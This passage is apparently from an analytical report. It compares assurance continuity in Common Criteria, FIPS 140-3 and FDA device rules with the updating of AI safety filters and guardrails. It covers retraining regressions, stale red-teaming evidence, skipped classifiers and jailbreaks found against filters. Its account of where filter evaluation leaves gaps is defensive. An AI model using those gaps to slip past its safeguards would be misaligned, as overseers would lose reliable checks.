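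Another of its examples is a change meant to make a product restart faster after a failed login. The description lists this as a performance improvement, but the product saves time by skipping several steps, including a check on values that its security functions use. IPA uses the example to show how to describe a change and doesn't give a verdict on it. A reviewer who saw only the words "performance improvement" would have no reason to ask about the missing check. Engineers who rewrite a safety filter to run faster could make the same kind of change, for instance by skipping a second classifier when the first gives a high-confidence result.

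A certificate that offers less assurance is easier to maintain. At EAL1, evaluators do not examine the source code, so CCDB gives an edit to the code as an example of a change that leaves the evidence intact. At EAL4 they do examine it, and IPA's checklist requires re-evaluation if the developer changes code that implements a security function. The edit may be equally dangerous in both products, but the EAL4 certificate rests on an inspection of code that has since changed.

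Weaker evidence is similarly easier to restore after an AI safety filter is updated. A developer that has only measured a miss rate on 1,000 prompts can restore all of its evidence by running the prompts again. A developer that also paid for 400 hours of red-teaming would have to repeat that work too. This is a reason to be careful when interpreting "all tests repeated" in an announcement, since a developer with weaker evidence can make that claim more easily.

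IPA's checklist is also much stricter than the release rules for AI filters described earlier. If the developer reruns the original tests and any of them gives an unexpected result, the product needs re-evaluation. Version 2 of Sangfor's guardrail, which missed attacks that version 1 had caught, would have needed re-evaluation under this rule. Allowing no failures is probably too strict for a classifier, because every version makes some mistakes. But a developer could reasonably require someone to explain each negative flip before release.

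### Small edits with large effects

CCDB distinguishes a change's effect on the product from its effect on the product's assurance. A developer can rewrite large parts of a product without affecting any security claim, but a change to one tiny part can undermine many. CCDB says no fixed method can sort changes into minor and major, and gives examples instead.

The best examples come from smart cards, where attackers may have the chip in their hands. They can try to read secrets from its power use, known as a side-channel attack, or disturb it with a voltage glitch or a laser so that it skips a security check. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Assurance Continuity* (2017), a guide to practical cases, gives verdicts on changes such as these:

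| Change | Verdict | Penetration testing |
|---|---|---|
| Code moved within the same memory | Minor, if the analysis finds no side effects | None |
| Code moved to a different memory, with no source change | Major | A minimum set, or none if the laboratory knows similar cases |
| Same chip design made in another factory | Major | A minimum set |
| Longer keys for RSA encryption | Major | Targeted tests may be enough |
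| One hardware block extended, and the whole chip laid out again | Major | Full |

The guide treats the change to a different memory as major, even though the developer has not altered any source code. It also treats longer RSA keys as a major change, which is perhaps more surprising because users would normally see them as an improvement. The new length could make the chip's countermeasures less effective at disguising its calculations, so an attacker might learn more by watching the chip.

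The last row is the closest to retraining a filter. Engineers describe a chip's circuits in code, and software turns this description into a physical layout. In the example, they edit only a small part of the code, but the software then lays out the whole chip again. The new chip may have the same functions and interfaces, but signals take different times to travel through it, and it probably reacts differently to glitches and lasers. Under the guide, it therefore counts as a completely new chip.

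Adding 2,000 examples to a filter's training data and retraining it is also a small edit to the input of an automatic process that rebuilds everything. A chip's logical functions should stay the same under the new layout, so the laboratory worries mainly about physical attacks. Retraining a filter, however, may change even its basic function of deciding what to block, which if anything makes the case for testing stronger.

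The guide does not require full testing after every major change. If production moves to another factory, for example, the laboratory can use measurements to show that the chip leaks about as much information as before, and test again for faults. The guide also lets a laboratory's experience with similar products replace some penetration tests. Relying on that experience saves money but provides weaker evidence, because the new product may differ from the others in a way that matters. The probe tests described earlier illustrate this risk, since two updates from one chat model to its successor changed the false-positive rate in opposite directions.

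### Repeated maintenance and the date of the evidence

Japan's scheme sets two limits on using maintenance to extend a certificate to a changed product. The first applies to products that have changed several times. According to IPA's *JISEC-Assurance Continuity*, the developer must consider the total change since the originally certified version as well as the difference from the previous version. Each new impact analysis report must list all changes since certification, including those the developer judged irrelevant to security. If the developer can show that each change is minor but not that the combined change is, the product needs re-evaluation.

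One reason is that many small losses can add up to a large one, like the misses that Sangfor's release rule could let build up from round to round. Interactions between changes are harder to spot. Suppose a product accepts requests of up to 4,000 tokens, and its filter reads each one in full. An engineer makes the filter stop reading after 4,000 tokens, which saves memory and makes no difference to users. A year later, another team lets users send 20,000 tokens, so the filter can leave up to 16,000 of them unread.

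With either change alone, the filter would still read every word, but with both it leaves most of a long request unread. The team that raises the limit could truthfully report that it has not changed the filter, and every result on the old test prompts would stay the same because none is longer than 4,000 tokens. A list of all changes since the original evaluation would make a reviewer more likely to notice the problem.

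Under the current CCDB text, a series of minor changes also counts as major when their effects on security combine. Neither CCDB nor IPA says how many changes this takes, so it is a matter of judgement. Developers of AI filters could at least compare every version with the one that red-teamers attacked, which would reveal a slow decline even when each step is too small to cause concern.

Maintenance also doesn't extend the certificate. If a product receives a five-year certificate in January 2026, a version accepted under maintenance in December 2029 still loses its certificate in January 2031. In the EU, validity should not normally exceed five years. The 2021 rules generally allowed maintenance for only two years after certification. Later rules allow it until the certificate expires, although Common Criteria's *Publications* page keeps a two-year limit for starting maintenance on products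 evaluated under the older 3.1 edition of the standard.

A fixed expiry date protects buyers when a developer's impact analyses are all correct but the evidence behind the certificate is getting old. In Japan, a successful and published re-assessment usually gives the product another five years, so a developer can extend the certificate only by having a laboratory assess the product against current attacks.

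Five years would be far too long for an AI filter, since researchers found a way around Fable 5's filter within days of its launch. The useful part of the rule is that it counts time from the last independent test and doesn't restart the count after an update. If red-teamers attacked a filter in June and the developer patched it in July, August and September, the September version's red-teaming result should still be dated June.

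### Urgent patches in the European scheme

Under the EU's definitions, the burden of proof is on whoever wants to avoid a re-evaluation. Since the amendment of December 2025, a minor change is one that "does not adversely impact" the assurance in the certificate, and a major change is one that "may" do so. A change with unknown effects is therefore major. The European Commission gives changing a product to fix an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change. CCDB is less strict and says a bug fix can be either minor or major.

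The stricter view is reasonable because a fix for a serious flaw changes code that matters for security, often in a hurry. But if customers had to wait for the re-evaluation, they would be left with a certified product that attackers know how to break. The same conflict arises under FIPS 140-3, the American standard for cryptographic modules.

The European scheme lets developers prepare for this. Its rules on assurance continuity, reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, cover patches that a company applies under an "assessed patch management process", provided the certification included that process. Evaluators can therefore examine how a company will make and deliver patches before anyone knows which flaws will need fixing.

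An assessment like this can find faults that would otherwise affect every patch, but it can't establish that any particular patch works. At Sangfor, for instance, an assessor could have spotted the weaknesses in the release rule before the first update, and correcting them once would have improved the checks on all six updates. The assessor could not have predicted which attacks version 2 would start to miss, so the developer would still have to test each version.

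The 2024 regulation also covers vulnerabilities found in certified products. The certificate holder analyses the vulnerability. If attackers can exploit it, the holder reports to the certification body, which informs the national authority. The report has to cover the necessary fixes and any wider implications, including for other products. If a product may no longer comply with the rules, the certification body can suspend its certificate. A suspended certificate remains valid, but the regulation limits how the holder can promote and use the product, and the holder has to tell its customers.

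AI developers could use something similar to a suspension. After a credible report of a weakness, a developer could mark an evaluation as "under review", restrict the riskiest uses and tell customers which results are in doubt. Fable 5 instead went from fully available to fully withdrawn when outsiders got around its filter. An intermediate step would be most useful when, as in that case, people disagree about how serious the weakness is.

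### When one certificate rests on another

A product's certificate can depend on another product's certificate as well as on evaluations of its own earlier versions. A smart card, for example, has a chip from one company and software from another. Evaluators of the chip examine its hardware and the software supplied with it, which may include a cryptographic library. Evaluators of the finished card can then use these results and concentrate on what the card maker added. Otherwise, every card maker would have to pay for another examination of the same chip.

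The weakness is that an error in the chip's evaluation can spread to everything built on it. In 2024 researchers disclosed EUCLEAK, a flaw in the cryptographic library of the large chip maker Infineon. The flaw had reportedly gone undetected through many evaluations over about 14 years. This may be a damning record for the laboratories, depending on how many of those evaluations included a fresh look at the faulty part of the library.

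Suppose a laboratory examining a library has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw. Ten laboratories working independently would all miss it about 11% of the time. But if one laboratory examines the library and nine others accept its result, the flaw goes undetected 80% of the time. Both cases produce ten certificates, so someone who only counted certificates would be equally confident in the library. EUCLEAK may have gone undetected for so long because many laboratories looked in the right place and missed it, or because few looked there at all. Better attack methods would help in the first case, and more repeated examinations in the second.

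The rules on changes make it easier for an old mistake to survive. Maintenance covers only what the developer has changed. In a re-evaluation, evaluators should consider new attacks, but they need not repeat the earlier analysis of unchanged parts. If that analysis was wrong, the mistake remains even when the developer correctly reports that the part has not changed. Impact analysis can reveal new problems caused by an update, but it cannot correct the original evaluation. To correct it, someone has to examine the unchanged part again, as in a re-assessment, and the certificate holder may never ask for one.

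The same can happen when several companies build products on one guardrail and each cites the guardrail's published tests, so that ten products rely on one set of results. Each company can add evidence by testing the guardrail inside its own product, with its own documents and instructions around the user's request. These tests would also catch some errors that the original tests could not, given how often added documents changed the verdicts of the guardrails that She and colleagues tested.

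Common Criteria is better than most AI documentation at recording what a result refers to. Each maintained version has its own identifier, with references to its security target and the report on its changes. If a flaw is found in a component, these records help people identify which certificates might be affected. Anthropic's reference to Fable 5's biology safeguards could mean either of two filters, so readers can't use it to tell which results a flaw in one filter might affect.

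### Impact analysis for a retrained filter

In an impact analysis, the developer traces a change through the design to the functions it affects and keeps the earlier evaluation results for everything else. At higher assurance levels, the evidence includes a map from the product's interfaces to its parts and eventually to the source code, which makes this tracing possible. A neural network has no comparable map. Training spreads what the network learns over many weights, and no one can identify the weights that block a given attack and show that an update left them unchanged.

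Even so, much of the procedure works for filters. In the third event in the hypothetical filter's history, a developer retrains version 1.0 to block a newly reported attack. An impact analysis might look like this:

| Evidence for version 1.0 | Affected by retraining? | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy on what to block | No | Keep it |
| Tests showing that the product stops an answer once the filter flags it | Probably not | Keep them after a quick rerun |
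| False-positive rate of 1% | Yes | Score the benign prompts again |
| 990 of 1,000 harmful prompts flagged | Yes | Score them again and list the negative flips |
| 400 hours of red-teaming with no universal jailbreak | Yes | Replay the stored attempts, then search again |

The analysis saves some work by separating the filter from the software around it, and it shows that the developer can update most of the affected evidence in an afternoon. The evidence in the last row is harder to update. For an ordinary product, the developer might argue that most of the 400 hours went into attacking parts that the change did not touch, so only a few hours need repeating. With a retrained network, the developer can't identify which parts those are. The change is major under the EU's definition because it may have weakened the filter somewhere.

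The evidence on probes suggests that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, so a brief retraining isn't necessarily minor just because it changes little. In Duan's tests, LoRA fine-tuning, which adds only a few new weights, damaged probes far more often than quantisation, which alters numbers throughout the model. Those tests changed the underlying model but not the probe, so the results don't apply directly to retraining a filter. But they fit CCDB's distinction between how much of a product changes and how much of the assurance is lost.

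The smart card guide relies on measurement where tracing fails. The laboratory can't deduce from the design how a chip from another factory will behave, so it measures the new chip and compares it with the old one. Filter developers can do the same with the prompt-by-prompt comparisons and automated attackers described earlier. Good results would justify a limited claim, such as that the new version did no worse than the old one against 10,000 stored attacks and a day of automated search. They would not show that the new version could withstand another 400 hours of effort by human attackers.

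Frequent retraining makes the strict approach expensive. A chip maker may lay out a new chip only occasionally and can plan for full testing, but Sangfor may retrain its guardrail several times a month. If every version needed 400 hours of red-teaming, three releases a month would take 1,200 hours, or about seven people working full time. Many smaller companies could not afford this, and even a large AI developer that could would have to delay each release until testing was done.

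Developers can also make tracing easier by building filters from separate parts. Suppose a filter has one classifier for weapons and another for cyberattacks, both receive the same text, and the product blocks a request if either flags it. Retraining the cyberattack classifier cannot change the weapons classifier's outputs. If the developer kept separate red-teaming results for the weapons classifier, it can keep using them, much as the maker of a conventional product can for an unchanged component. A single network that handles both subjects may be cheaper to run, but the developer would need new evidence on weapons after each retraining, even one that added only cyberattack examples.

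## Cryptographic modules: when a security patch must wait for validation

US federal agencies may encrypt sensitive data only with products that have passed government validation. When a vendor fixes a flaw in one of these products, the fixed version has not yet been validated, so an agency may have to choose between a flawed product and an unvalidated one. A strict duty to re-evaluate can therefore make the agency less secure. The validation programme has a faster route for urgent patches, which is meant to reduce this problem.

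A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that encrypts a product's data, creates its keys and checks digital signatures. A standard called FIPS 140-3 sets the requirements for modules. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run the validation programme. Accredited laboratories test each module, and the two agencies review the test reports and issue certificates.

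NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) sets out the programme's rules. For US agencies, data encrypted with an unvalidated module counts as unprotected plaintext. Canada recommends but does not require validated modules for its government departments, and private companies can choose whether to use them.

Laboratories mostly check that a module meets a list of requirements. For many encryption algorithms, the same key and message always give the same output, so a laboratory can compare a new version's outputs with known correct answers. Safety filters have no comparable specification of correct outputs, so evaluators have to rely on prompts that people have labelled.

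### What the certificate names

A certificate names the vendor, the module's version and the operating environment in which the laboratory tested it, such as a particular operating system and processor. A user who modifies the module loses the validation.

The rules are less strict for moving an unchanged software module to another compatible operating system. The vendor may declare that the module still complies, but NIST then makes no statement about whether it works correctly there. If the vendor wants the same assurance as for the original environment, a laboratory has to retest the algorithms and run the full regression suite in the new one.

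Developers could use the same two labels when they update the model underneath an unchanged filter. For an activation probe, "tested with the new model" is a much stronger claim than "expected to work with the new model", because some updates changed the false-positive rate substantially in Shire and Kim's tests.

An unchanged module can also lose its active status. atsec (2020), a testing laboratory, reported that NIST planned to move certificates to a "historical" list if they relied on an older standard for agreeing on encryption keys. Vendors could return a certificate to the active list by showing that the module met the newer standard or by dropping the old claim. Under Common Criteria, the certificate holder decides whether to ask for a re-assessment, so an outdated certificate is more likely to go unchallenged.

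### Four routes for a changed module

NIST lists twelve kinds of submission, some of them for matters such as a new brand name or a new enclosure. Four cover most changes to a module's code:

| Route | When it applies | What the laboratory tests | Rules the module must meet | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change without security relevance | No security-relevant item is affected | Requirements the change affects | Those at the original validation | Unchanged |
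| Vulnerability fix | Security changes only correct a published flaw | Affected requirements and part of the regression suite | Mostly those at the original validation | Unchanged |
| Limited update | Less than 30% of security-relevant items change | Affected requirements and the whole regression suite | Current | New, normally five years |
| Full validation | The module is new or the changes are more extensive | Everything | Current | New, normally five years |

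On the first three routes, earlier results still count for requirements that the change does not affect, except those the regression suite retests. The laboratory goes through the complete list of requirements itself rather than relying only on the vendor's opinion of which ones are unaffected. It also looks for requirements that apply to the new version but did not apply to the old one.

Even a change that doesn't affect security needs some testing. If the changed code compiles to different binaries (the files that run) on two devices, the laboratory has to test each binary. A developer who moves a safety filter to different hardware could follow the same rule by rerunning the stored prompts there, since the same weights can give slightly different scores on another chip.

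The 30% limit applies separately to each of five kinds of item: algorithms, keys and other sensitive values, security services, self-tests, and the module's security states. For example, changing two of ten services counts as 20%. NIST can reject the vendor's count and require a full validation.

A percentage like this is easy to check, but it gives every item the same weight. In a module with 20 algorithms, replacing the random number generator would count as a 5% change, although the strength of every new key may depend on it. The laboratory still has to test the replacement and run the regression suite. The risk lies in the earlier results that the module carries over, because the percentage is a poor measure of how many other functions a change could affect.

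NIST also measures the change from the previously validated version. Four updates that each replace a different quarter of a module's services would all be under the limit, but together they would replace every service. The programme partly compensates by requiring each update to go through the whole regression suite and comply with current rules.

The limit would work badly for a retrained filter. If a product has five safety components and the developer retrains one, that counts as a 20% change, but the retrained component may now judge any prompt differently. Measuring the percentage of verdicts that changed would be better, though even a low percentage could include some attacks that the old filter blocked and the new one allows.

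### How long validation takes

On November 30, 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 181 modules. It had 205 on August 16, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process*, which keeps daily copies of the list. Of the 172 November modules that NIST names, 13 were waiting for a review to start, 69 were under review, and 52 were waiting for the laboratory to resolve comments.

Nine of the 13 had been waiting since October 28 or later, which suggests that most reviews now start fairly soon. The other four had been waiting since 2025. NIST starts a review only after the laboratory has paid a fee, so those four may have been waiting for payment rather than for a reviewer.

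The whole process can still take many months. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel module shows that its review started after 250 days and reached the final stage after 341 days, in May 2026. Archer (2026) announced in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* that the software company SafeLogic had submitted an encryption library on May 19. NIST's list shows that the review was still at the comment stage 195 days later. These periods don't include laboratory testing, which happens before submission.

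The list does not identify which submissions are urgent patches, so these figures do not show how long the faster route takes. Under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, NIST waived its fee for vulnerability fixes and processed them as quickly as changes that were not security-relevant, according to atsec's *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020).

In 2024 NIST temporarily issued interim certificates, which last two years instead of five, to shorten the queue. For these it relied more on the laboratories' reports and did less checking itself. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* describes the result as "reduced assurance". Vendors had until December 1, 2024 to submit modules for interim validation. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* explains that they could still get vulnerability fixes validated for a module with an interim certificate. They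 could also convert the certificate to a five-year one through a further submission.

It is reasonable for a validation based on a lighter review to expire sooner. An AI developer could similarly release a patched filter after a few hours of automated tests and set the result to expire in perhaps 30 days, by which time red-teamers would have to finish testing the new version.

NIST is also trying to shorten this delay with a project to automate parts of validation (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026).

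### Validated and flawed, or patched and unvalidated

NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last updated August 2026) explains whether a security patch invalidates a module. The old version keeps its validation, but the patched version has none because nobody has tested the changed code under the programme.

Suppose an agency encrypts its files with version 3.0 of a validated library. Researchers publish a flaw that lets attackers recover the keys, and the vendor releases version 3.0.1 a few days later. The official status of the two versions then changes as follows:

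| Stage | Version 3.0 | Version 3.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers publish the flaw | Validated, flaw known to attackers | Not yet available |
| Vendor releases the patch | Validated, flaw known to attackers | Flaw fixed, not validated |
| Revalidation finishes | Normally removed from the certificate | Validated |

While the patched version awaits revalidation, an agency that insists on a validated version has to keep using the one that attackers know how to break. When revalidation finishes, the vulnerable version normally loses its validation. The vendor can keep it on the certificate only by showing that the flaw doesn't affect users who follow the module's security instructions.

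NIST strongly recommends installing the patch. It also urges the vendor to have a laboratory test the new version quickly and submit it for validation. But NIST leaves the final decision to each agency, saying it lacks both the information and the authority to make it.

This advice is hard to reconcile with the rule about plaintext. Under a literal reading of that rule, an agency that installs the patch has stopped protecting its data, although in practice the data is probably much safer. The agency would have to defend its decision to an auditor, so a cautious official might prefer to keep the flawed version because it is validated.

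The advice is sound when attackers can readily use the flaw. If they have a 1% chance of succeeding each day and revalidation takes 60 days, an agency that waits has about a 45% chance of a breach. The patch would have to be very unreliable for installing it immediately to be worse than waiting. But if the attack is so difficult that the daily chance is 0.01%, the chance of a breach over 60 days is about 0.6%. A 2% chance that the patch causes an equally serious failure that the laboratory would have caught would then be a good reason to wait.

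Retraining a filter is probably more likely to break something than patching a module, but the automated tests described earlier take only a few hours, so they are almost always worth running first.

NIST requires vendors to deal with published vulnerabilities that affect a module's security even after validation, and it can revoke the certificates of those who do not, so vendors cannot leave a flaw alone to avoid revalidation. But the flawed version may stay validated, so agencies can't assume that a module with a valid certificate has no known flaw. Similarly, an AI developer that confirms a universal jailbreak should stop quoting "none found" for that filter without waiting for the replacement.

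### Keeping other changes out of an urgent patch

The vulnerability route was a response to complaints about delay. Thales' *Reconciling Vulnerability Responses within FIPS 140 Security Certifications* (2018) describes how a working group spent two years on a proposal for a quick update that would avoid the usual set of tests. NIST adopted the proposal in May 2018. The European Common Criteria scheme can assess a company's patching process in advance, while under the NIST route a laboratory checks each patch with a smaller set of tests.

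One objection is that vendors will add other changes to the patch. A vendor with a new key generator ready could include it in an urgent fix and have it tested with only part of the regression suite. The generator would need at least a limited update, with the whole suite, if submitted separately.

According to atsec, NIST began under the previous standard to accept non-security-relevant changes in the same package as a vulnerability fix. Vendors no longer needed a second submission for those changes, but the laboratory had more changes to sort through.

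The 2025 manual is stricter. The flaw must have an entry in CVE, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and any security-relevant change must serve only to correct that flaw. The vendor may make other changes, such as updating the version number the module displays, only if the fix directly requires them. The laboratory must confirm that the vendor has changed nothing else. If a different laboratory did the original testing, the vendor must give the new laboratory the source code of both versions, and the new laboratory also checks for unintentional changes.

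The vendor also gains little by using this route for an ordinary update, because the certificate keeps its old expiry date and normally no longer lists the previous version.

These limits depend on comparing two versions of the source code, and that comparison would show very little for a retrained filter. The developer can show that it added only examples of the reported attack to the training data, but retraining can still cause unrelated regressions, as it did in Sangfor's second round.

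A filter developer can instead compare the verdicts of the old and new versions. Before retraining, the developer writes down which attack the patch is meant to stop, much as a CVE entry identifies a flaw before the laboratory checks the fix. The developer then runs both versions on all its stored prompts and separates the changed verdicts that fit the description from those that don't.

Suppose a filter update changes 240 verdicts. In 200 cases, the new version blocks the reported attack. The other 40 are 25 harmless coding questions that it now flags and 15 old attacks that it now lets through. Someone should review all 40 before release. Anthropic's July classifier for Fable 5 would probably have newly flagged some harmless coding questions too.

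An AI developer could reasonably allow some extra false alarms in an urgent patch and correct them later. The 15 reopened attacks are more serious, and the developer could run the old version alongside the new one until the new one blocks them.

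## Medical AI in the United States: changes approved in advance, and clearance by comparison with earlier devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve some changes to medical AI before the manufacturer makes them, whereas the validation programme for cryptographic modules checks a patch after the vendor has written it. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission, as long as each passes the tests in the plan.

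Congress wrote these optional plans into law in December 2022. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) summarises the guidance's main rules, which match those in the December 2024 edition. The 2024 edition also includes examples with hypothetical devices.

### What a change plan contains

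The plan starts with a description of modifications, which lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach. It also covers how often updates will happen, whether they will be automatic, and whether they will go to every device or only to certain hospitals. The FDA recommends that the plan include only a small number of changes, each specific enough to test.

The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the model. It includes the pass marks, so the FDA reviews them before anyone knows how a new version will score. A manufacturer that chose its pass marks afterwards could set them just below whatever the new version achieved. The tests should compare each version with both the original device and the last modified one, whereas Sangfor's rule left out the comparison with the original.

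The impact assessment covers the risks of each change alone, how the changes affect each other, and their combined effect. This could catch changes that are harmful only in combination, like the pair described earlier that left most of a long request unread.

Every planned change has to keep the device within its intended use. The FDA's examples show where some of the limits are:

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
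|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients instead of doctors |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Better detection, and more models of X-ray machine | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |
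| Imaging system that highlights possible cancers | Faster analysis, if accuracy stays above set levels | Patients outside the intended population |

In the ventilator example, which is the strictest, the manufacturer makes a change that was in the plan but cannot use the planned method for deciding which answers are correct. It has to go back to the FDA because authorisation covers the change and the method together.

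Changing the plan itself generally needs a new submission too. In a webinar on the guidance, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff explain that a plan applies only to the version of the device with which the FDA authorised it. A manufacturer that makes a significant change outside the plan must get the plan authorised again for the new version. Although the guidance is not binding, an authorised plan is, and the FDA can take legal action, including seizing devices, against a manufacturer that departs from its plan.

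### A patient alarm with two limits

One of the FDA's examples resembles a safety filter. Software in an intensive care unit monitors a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the false-alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity (one minus the miss rate) must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

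The FDA does not set specific numbers. Suppose the original software detects 90% of episodes and the plan allows a loss of up to 3 percentage points. A retrained version detects 885 of 1,000 test episodes, or 88.5%. This is above the 87% minimum, but the 95% confidence interval starts at about 86.5%, so the manufacturer has not shown that the true rate is at least 87%, and the version fails. It would have passed if it had detected 2,655 of 3,000 episodes, also 88.5%, because the whole interval would have been above 87%.

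Under this kind of rule, a small test set makes it harder for the manufacturer to pass. Sangfor's release rule, by contrast, compared scores without an interval, so a version could pass because the test was too small to reveal a loss. The limits on false alarms and missed episodes are also separate, as in Sandoval and Topcu's rule for repaired classifiers.

The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. The plan must also explain how the manufacturer will keep developers from seeing the test data and how newer data will supplement or replace old data as patients and treatments change.

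If the retrained software misses a limit and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer records it and does not release the change. The manufacturer may test again if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a hospital attaching some recordings to the wrong patients. This exception is reasonable, but a manufacturer has more reason to look for faults in a test it failed than in one it passed. Checking the data equally carefully before every test would reduce this bias.

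In a second scenario, the retrained software performs as well as before and can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise the predictions, because the plan had no method for testing them. Similarly, if a filter retrained on cyberattacks also seems better at blocking weapons requests, the developer needs separate evidence before claiming that improvement.

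### Why a reused test set gets weaker

Good medical test data is expensive, so a manufacturer will want to reuse it across updates. But each result influences what the manufacturer tries next. Even if it never sees the test cases, it keeps changes that raised the score and drops changes that lowered it. Some of those increases will be due to luck, so over many updates the manufacturer fits the software to that particular test set.

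Suppose a developer trains 50 versions of a filter, all with a true miss rate of 5%, and tests them on the same 1,000 harmful prompts. If their misses are independent, the best-scoring version will miss only about 3.5% of the prompts. The developer would release it as an improvement, although it is no better than the others.

Repeated tests also make it more likely that at least one unacceptable update passes. If each unacceptable update has a 5% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%.

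The FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this bias, but it does not prescribe a method. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) proposes one. The method limits the chance of approving even one unacceptable update over the whole series, and it accounts for how earlier results affect what the developer submits later.

If the developer learns only whether each version passed, there is one possible first version, two possible second versions, four possible third versions and so on. Over ten tests, this makes 1,023 possible versions. Dividing a 5% error allowance equally among them would leave about 0.005% for each. On a small test set, hardly any good update could pass such a strict test. The paper instead uses procedures in which, when a version passes, its share of the allowance carries over to later tests. In its experiments, these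 procedures protected against overfitting and approved more of the acceptable updates than existing methods.

Developers of safety filters can reuse some tests more freely than others. If a stored attack gets through the new version, the filter has a real weakness, no matter how many times the developer has used that attack. But the miss rate measured on a heavily reused set of prompts will probably be too low, especially if some of the prompts have ended up in the training data. A company that updates its filter three times a month could have a separate team hold a second set and report only whether each version passes or fails. The company could also replace some of the prompts regularly and run older versions on the new ones to keep the scores comparable.

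### The 510(k) route

Most medical AI in the US reaches the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness. The highest-risk devices normally need premarket approval, which is more demanding and usually involves clinical trials.

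*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 AI devices cleared up to 2023 and found that 668 (96.7%) went through 510(k). Fewer than half of the devices had a reported sample size, and the median reported size was 300. Only six had a reported randomised trial.

A cleared device needs a new 510(k) if the manufacturer makes a major change to its intended use or a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA explains how to apply this test to software in *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017). According to a summary of the 2016 draft by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, a manufacturer usually needs no new 510(k) for a change made only to strengthen cybersecurity, if it affects nothing else in the device, or for one that only returns the device to its cleared specifications.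 The manufacturer will probably need a new 510(k) if the change could create or alter a hazardous situation, requires a new safety measure, or affects how the device works clinically.

The exemption for security updates would rarely apply to retraining a safety filter, because retraining can change any of the filter's decisions. Encrypting a patient monitor's network connection, by contrast, should not change which patients set off the alarm.

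The exemption for returning a device to its specifications is a closer match for resetting a probe's threshold after a model update. But Shire and Kim's results show that a reset can restore the false-positive rate without restoring the miss rate, so a developer that wants to use such an exemption should include both rates in the specification.

### Long chains of comparison

A predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device. Pai and Mordaunt (2021) warn in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* that such chains can quickly make it hard to tell why the FDA considered a device equivalent. Common Criteria certificates can also depend on one another, but a certified smart card normally contains the chip whose certificate it relies on, whereas a new medical device may share no parts with its predicate.

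*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 155 AI devices that went through 510(k) in 2024. These devices used 141 different primary predicates, of which only 91 were identified as AI devices. Of the 155 devices, 126 relied on a single predicate. All but four of the predicates had also gone through 510(k), so nearly every chain went back at least one more step. Chains are therefore common in medical AI, but these figures don't measure whether the devices in them are less safe.

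Surgical mesh has had longer to build up such chains. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identified 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each and checked the FDA's public summaries for evidence on them. Two were on the market before the current law, and six had no summary in the FDA's database. The summaries for the other three mentioned laboratory tests without giving results, and none presented clinical data. Manufacturers may have sent the FDA more than the summaries contain, but outsiders can't check what hundreds of later clearances were based on.

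*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* explains that comparing a new device with an earlier one (its predicate) supports only the claim that the new device adds no new hazards and works at least as well. If the predicate was unsafe, the new device may be unsafe in the same way. The paper quotes an estimate that about 4.3% of devices cite a predicate that has been recalled.

To measure how much harm comes from relying on recalled predicates, researchers would need a lot of data comparing recalls among devices that have them and similar devices that don't. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found that 197 (6.2%) of 3,194 devices cleared from 2008 to 2023 had been recalled. If 4.3% of those devices had recalled predicates, that group would contain only about 137 devices, and the average rate would predict eight or nine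 recalls among them. Even a doubling of the risk would be hard to distinguish from chance. Only 11 of the 3,194 devices had a recall in the most serious category, so researchers could learn almost nothing about the worst failures from a study of this size.

Other recall studies instead compare routes to market. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, describes an analysis of 113 of the most serious recalls between 2005 and 2009, 80 of which (71%) involved devices that had gone through 510(k). The review also gives figures for 2003 to 2007 in which 510(k) accounted for about 93% of submissions under the two routes, so its share of serious recalls was no larger than its share of submissions would suggest.

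*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021), a study of 28,556 devices, provides the best evidence for defenders of 510(k). Devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall hazard (the rate of recall at any given time) of 510(k) devices, and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. Of the recalled devices, 97% had gone through 510(k), but this largely reflects how many devices use that route. Defenders can also argue that more clinical testing would not always help, because trials are often too small to reveal rare malfunctions.

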